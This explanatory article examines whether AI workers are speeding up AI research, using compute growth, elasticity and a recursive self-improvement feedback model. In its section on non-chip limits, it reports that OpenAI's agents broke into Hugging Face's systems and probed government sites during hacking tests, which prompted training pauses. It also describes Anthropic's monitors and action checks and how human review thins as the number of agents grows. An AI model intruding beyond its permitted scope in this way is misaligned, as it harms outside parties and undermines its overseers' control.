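| 0.5 | 1.41 times as many | 29% less |
| 1 | Twice as many | The same |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times as many | 41% more |

If the price elasticity of customer demand (ε) is 0.5, the efficiency gain frees compute for research. If ε is 1, the gain frees none, and if ε is above 1, customers want more compute than they did before the gain.

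Recent prices and spending look more like the last row. In September 2026 Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which it says costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5, through a lower price and better efficiency. After such a cut, customers have to buy two-thirds more tasks to spend the same amount. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that spending by existing customers rose about ninefold over the year to September, even counting those who cut back or left.

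We can't attribute the whole ninefold rise to lower prices. The models also became able to do new kinds of work, especially in programming, and customers would have spent more on them even at the old prices. Opus 5.5 came out at the very end of the period, so its price cut can explain little of the increase. Measuring ε would require comparing customers who faced different prices for the same model.

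When tokens get cheaper, developers can also afford to use more of them on each task, by having a model reason for longer, try several solutions or check its own work. If the price of a token falls by half and each task uses three times as many tokens, each task costs 50% more.

The rebound doesn't reduce the total number of AI workers. At an ε of 1.5, customers buy nearly three times as much AI work when the compute per task halves. But most of these AI workers write software or answer customer questions for other companies, so they don't help find the next efficiency gain. They contribute indirectly, by earning money that the AI company can spend on research and chips.

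### The chips don't stay fixed

In the fullest version of Cunningham and colleagues' model of AI research, more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more compute, which produces better AI. They think this is "self-evidently" happening already at individual companies. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was nearly 15 times as high as a year earlier and its compute costs were four times as high, based on figures in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

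The total computing power of the world's AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion leave out this growth because they hold hardware fixed. If runtime efficiency also rises threefold a year, which is within the range of the earlier estimates, the number of AI workers the world's chips could run grows about tenfold a year.

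| Years from now | New chips only | Better algorithms only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 3,300 | 3,000 | 9,900 |
| 2 | 10,900 | 9,000 | 98,000 |
| 3 | 35,900 | 27,000 | 970,000 |

The gains from new chips and from efficiency multiply, so we compare their logarithms to see how much each contributes. New chips account for ln 3.3 / ln 9.9, or about 52% of the growth. If efficiency rose only 2.5-fold a year, Tadepalli's central estimate, the share from new chips would be 57%.

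Whether a forecast can reasonably hold hardware fixed therefore depends on how long a period it covers. The stock of chips grows by about half in four months, which makes little difference if several years of progress happen in that time. Companies also can't speed up deliveries much at short notice if they have to order capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Over three years, however, the stock grows 36-fold, and a forecast that leaves this out will miss about half of the growth in the number of workers.

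Leading companies have added compute faster than the world as a whole. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and the company plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Leading companies can't keep outpacing the world for long. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two leading companies start with 20% of the world's AI compute and increase theirs fourfold a year while the world's total triples. They would have about 80% of it within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the whole industry's, and fourfold growth would require spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year. That spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output.

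If growth in hardware slows for this reason, efficiency gains will account for more of the increase in AI workers. There could also be too many chips for a while. Anthropic has signed deals worth roughly $800 billion, and Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the chips arrive. That is more than twice Anthropic's annualized revenue for the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic warns investors that new hardware may arrive before the revenue to pay for it. Anthropic would then owe most of the money whether or not it used the chips, so running more AI researchers on them would cost little extra.

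### When something other than chips sets the limit

Even with spare chips, a company may not be able to use more agents. Claude does not work fully autonomously in any of the research that Anthropic measured, so people still have to set goals, supervise and judge results. At Anthropic, an automated system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and people see only about 50 of the most serious. With ten times as many agents and the same number of human reviewers, people would see about one flagged record in 20,000 instead of one in 2,000.

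Another automated system checks each agent's actions before they take effect, usually within seconds. In August it blocked more than 21,000 decisions, or one in 47,000. For an agent that acts every 80 seconds, a four-second check adds about 5% to the time its work takes. That delay is small today, but it would matter more for workers that think 50 times as fast as people, unless the checks became faster too.

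Companies have also stopped work on purpose. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused some of its training (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI paused trial-and-error training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

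Anthropic disclosed that month, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had taken a similar step and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. It also disclosed in its prospectus that it delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, while it was still short of compute for its customers.

A pause in training doesn't by itself reduce the number of AI workers, and may increase it for a time, since the chips used for training can run existing models instead. OpenAI's next pause, in late September, also halted "inference with tool-use (defined broadly) for our most capable models", as quoted by the Associated Press in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). An AI researcher that can't use tools can't edit a program or start an experiment, so a halt like this idles the best AI workers however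 many chips the company has. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

These interruptions have not stopped the field. In November METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

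A company can also gain chips while its agents are paused. At the recent rate of growth, the world's stock of AI compute increases by about 35% in three months. A company whose own stock grew at that rate could pause its agents for three months and restart with about a third more of them, even if the algorithms hadn't improved.

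## Whether more AI workers have sped up AI research so far

METR found that Anthropic develops AI about twice as fast as it did a year earlier, but that alone doesn't show how much AI workers contributed. Anthropic's spending on compute for R&D and internal use grew about fivefold in a year, and the extra chips would have sped up research even without AI workers. To work out the AI workers' contribution, we need to know how much more research gets done when AI improves.

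### A loop with three links

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI gets more research done, and more research leads to better algorithms. If the loop is strong enough, progress keeps speeding up even when a company adds no people or chips, which they call *self-sustaining acceleration*.

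Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%. Suppose 1% better algorithms make AI 2% more capable, 1% more capability gets 0.5% more research done, and 1% more research eventually makes algorithms 0.8% better. The original 1% improvement then leads to a further improvement of

2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8%

The next round adds 0.64%, the one after that adds 0.51%, and the effect shrinks toward zero. If the elasticities multiplied to more than 1, each round would add more than the one before. Because they are multiplied together, one low elasticity can offset two high ones.

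The last link is r, the returns to research. In the toy model of researchers writing papers, the first two links multiplied to 1, because doubling efficiency doubled the amount of research. That may not hold at today's companies, where people still do part of the research and experiments still need chips.

### Fifteen per cent needed, nine per cent found

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 second with 164.

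They estimate that both training efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year, which makes r equal to ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. They also find that a model's ECI rises by about 6.5 points each time the logarithm of its training compute rises by 1, or about 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that doubling training efficiency has the same effect. If x is the proportional gain in research from one more ECI point, acceleration is self-sustaining when

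1 × 6.5 × x > 1

so x has to exceed about 0.15. With r at 1, finding the next doubling of efficiency as quickly as the last takes twice as much research. AI that is 4.5 points better has to supply that extra research, which requires a gain of roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, for example, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

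To estimate the actual gain, they start in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster, and one found that it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is

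4<sup>1/16</sup> ≈ 1.09

or 9% per point, well short of 15%. Reaching the threshold over those 16 points would have required roughly a tenfold gain in productivity.

The strength of the whole loop is about 0.56, which is too weak to sustain an acceleration. Still, all the rounds, 1 + 0.56 + 0.31 and so on, add up to about 2.3, so the loop would eventually more than double the effect of an improvement from outside it. AI workers can therefore speed up progress a great deal, but the company still depends on new chips and staff to keep progress accelerating.

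### How easily the answer changes

The table puts other plausible inputs into the same formula. Only the first row is the paper's own estimate.

| Change to the inputs | Gain needed per ECI point | Estimated gain per point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| AI makes staff twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% | 0.28 |
| Labour counts for only a third of research | 15% | 3% | 0.19 |
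| Training efficiency improves tenfold a year | 7% | 9% | 1.2 |
| Tenfold a year, with staff twice as productive | 7% | 4% | 0.59 |

The weakest input is the fourfold gain, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. People are bad at judging how much faster a tool makes them. METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about overall risk. The calculation also combines figures for different models, since the survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the gap between 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8.

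Even if staff really are four times as productive, research as a whole speeds up by less than that. If labour has a third of the weight and the supply of experiments stays the same, the speedup is a factor of 4<sup>1/3</sup>, or about 1.6.

The growth in training efficiency matters just as much. The estimate that it triples each year comes from a 2024 paper, but Ho's best guess is tenfold growth a year. That would roughly double r and lower the threshold to 7%, which is below the estimated gain. The conclusion that AI progress isn't yet sustaining its own acceleration therefore depends on which of two defensible estimates we choose.

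The figure of 6.5 also has a weakness. If better algorithms help most in larger training runs, as comparing the transformer with the LSTM suggests, doubling efficiency on fixed chips would add fewer than 4.5 points.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate the gain per point without a survey. From an older study of how developers can trade training compute for inference compute, they calculate that one more ECI point is worth as much as running 15 to 30% more copies. If companies spend efficiently, the effect of those extra copies on research depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI workers. At a 10% share, each point would add only 1.5 to 3%. The share would have to be at least half to reach the threshold.

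This second estimate is much lower than 9%, though it may be too low. It treats a better model as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, which leaves out work that no number of weaker models could do. Nobody outside the companies knows the share. In a METR note, Cunningham and Whitfill, who co-wrote the paper, call the calibration "very loose". They say the most uncertain link is how much a gain in capability speeds up algorithmic progress, and they don't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

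Tadepalli's 49% isn't directly comparable with this calibration, which estimates how much today's AI already adds to research.

### Signs that the loop is getting stronger

The 9% figure is an average over 16 points, and the later points may have raised productivity more than the earlier ones. If AI made researchers 1.4 times as productive after the first eight points and four times as productive after all 16, each of the first eight would have added about 4% and each of the last eight about 14%, which is close to the threshold.

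Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. They argue that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did much more for research than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because a model that can barely write a paragraph is little help to a researcher, even if it is much better than the previous model. They also cite Anthropic's comparison of AI and human research decisions. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the human researchers 50% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

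OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That shows rapidly growing use, but the share was at most 1% at the start, and we can't tell from the ratio how large it is now.

A stronger loop might also speed up progress only temporarily. Suppose training involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that one ten times as efficient cuts the total compute by 45%, which raises overall efficiency 1.8-fold. Further improvements to it can't push the overall gain past twofold. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a trained model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model. So AI could soon use up the improvements it is best at finding.

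### What the companies measure

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly publish how much of their AI research AI performs. Anthropic rated its own work on a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint, Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August, and more than 90% was at AL3 or above.

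This is a large change in how people work, but it doesn't measure how much faster they make progress. Suppose the tasks that Claude leads used to take up 26% of researchers' time and now take none. By Amdahl's law, research would be 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). The true gain could be larger, because AI also speeds up work that people still direct, or smaller, if nobody would have bothered to do many of these tasks before. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work.

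Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). But the company said it didn't yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than people had worked.

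An agent's workday measures running time, however, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full day to the total. OpenAI also used AI to judge whether agents succeeded at their tasks, and left out the cases where the outcome was uncertain. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Only a tiny share of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Each active experimenter was running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but OpenAI points out that it also had much more compute. It expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures.

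Outsiders have had little chance to check any of this. The closest thing to an audit is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it, so access to a company's data doesn't settle how much faster AI has made its research.

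### Eight times as much code

In programming, the amount of work can grow much faster than progress. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much new code into the company's software per day as in 2021–2024.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates what this implies for researchers' total output. He assumes that lines of code are as useful and concise as before, and finds that under every economic model he tries, coding agents alone have made researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. The assumption about code is the easiest to doubt, because if agents use twice as many lines for the same job, the eightfold increase in code represents only a fourfold increase in work done.

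Kwa's estimate is consistent with Anthropic's. If researchers are twice as productive and labour has a third of the weight in research, research speeds up by only 26%. Even the fourfold gain that staff reported would speed it up by only about 60%. All three figures could be right, since one describes how people feel about their own work, another how much they produce, and the third how fast the company's research moves.

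More code also creates more work for the people who check it. The Next Web reports that human code review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more. If ten reviewers can each check five changes a day, the company can add only 50 changes a day, and running more agents just lengthens the queue. Anthropic still got eight times as much code through, so its reviewers must have become faster, received help from AI or checked less carefully. If they checked less carefully, some of the time saved will go into fixing mistakes later.

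AI may be easing other delays. OpenAI says that researchers post fewer requests for technical help in one of its main internal channels, and that one team has stopped holding help sessions because attendance fell. But OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as these obstacles shrink. When it restricted work on Astra in August, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models quickly offset about 85% of that drop, so researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips.

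### More automation without a visible acceleration

A skeptic can argue that if AI workers were speeding up research a lot, AI would be improving noticeably faster. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, writes that an upward curve in benchmark results would be the clearest signal, but the benchmarks don't clearly show that coding agents have caused one. Epoch AI dates the current, faster trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to early 2024, a year before Claude Code came out, so coding agents can't have started it. Todd concludes that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

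One reply is that the effects take time to appear. Research done with a better model helps produce an even better one only after the company has tested the new ideas and trained a successor. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* calculates how this delay limits the loop. If R is the strength of the feedback relative to the rising difficulty of research, and τ is the time before an improvement makes research more productive, the effect of that improvement can't grow faster than

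ln R / τ

With an R of 1.2 and a delay of six months, the effect takes at least 1.9 years to double. Claude's share of leading research tasks rose between February and August 2026, so even a self-sustaining loop that began then might not show up in benchmarks yet. In the model, fast progress also does not prove that such a loop exists, because a company can move quickly by adding chips and people.

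Another reply is that AI may be contributing more even if the pace of progress is steady. As ideas get harder to find, a company needs more research to keep the same pace, and AI workers may now be doing some of that extra research. To test this, we would need to know how fast the company would have progressed without them.

Both replies show why the lack of acceleration isn't strong evidence against the loop. But neither is evidence for it, since we would see the same steady trend if AI workers had contributed very little. The delay also explains the steady trend less well with each new generation of models. If AI leads half of the research for two years and the trend still hasn't changed, the skeptic's argument will be much stronger.

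### What companies could publish

*When AI Builds AI*, a report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. OpenAI thinks the law should require companies to track their progress publicly. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its internal systems, partly so they can monitor measures like the share of work that Claude leads.

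Cunningham and colleagues list the data that would help most. These are the main items for measuring the three links:

| Data | What we could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models released since 2024 | How fast algorithms are improving |
| Gains from new algorithms at several sizes of training run | Whether those gains continue without larger runs |
| Numbers of researchers and engineers, by seniority | How fast human research effort is growing |
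| Total R&D spending, with an index of input prices | How fast research effort as a whole is growing |
| Spending on experiments and on running AI workers, over time | How much each input contributes |
| Share of technical advances that AI produced | Whether AI contributes discoveries as well as code |
| Trials that give staff models of different ability | How much research one more ECI point adds |
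| Results of AI, human and mixed teams on real training problems | What a company gets for its money from each |

Some of these would reveal commercial secrets, and the trials would be expensive. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that would also show whether AI speeds up capabilities work more than safety work, and whether human oversight keeps up.

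One of the suggestions that would be easiest to carry out is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both. If they said extra researchers alone would add little but doubling both would add a lot, the company would probably gain more from using freed compute for experiments than for more AI workers. Their answers would still be guesses, but managers do make such choices whenever they divide up a budget.
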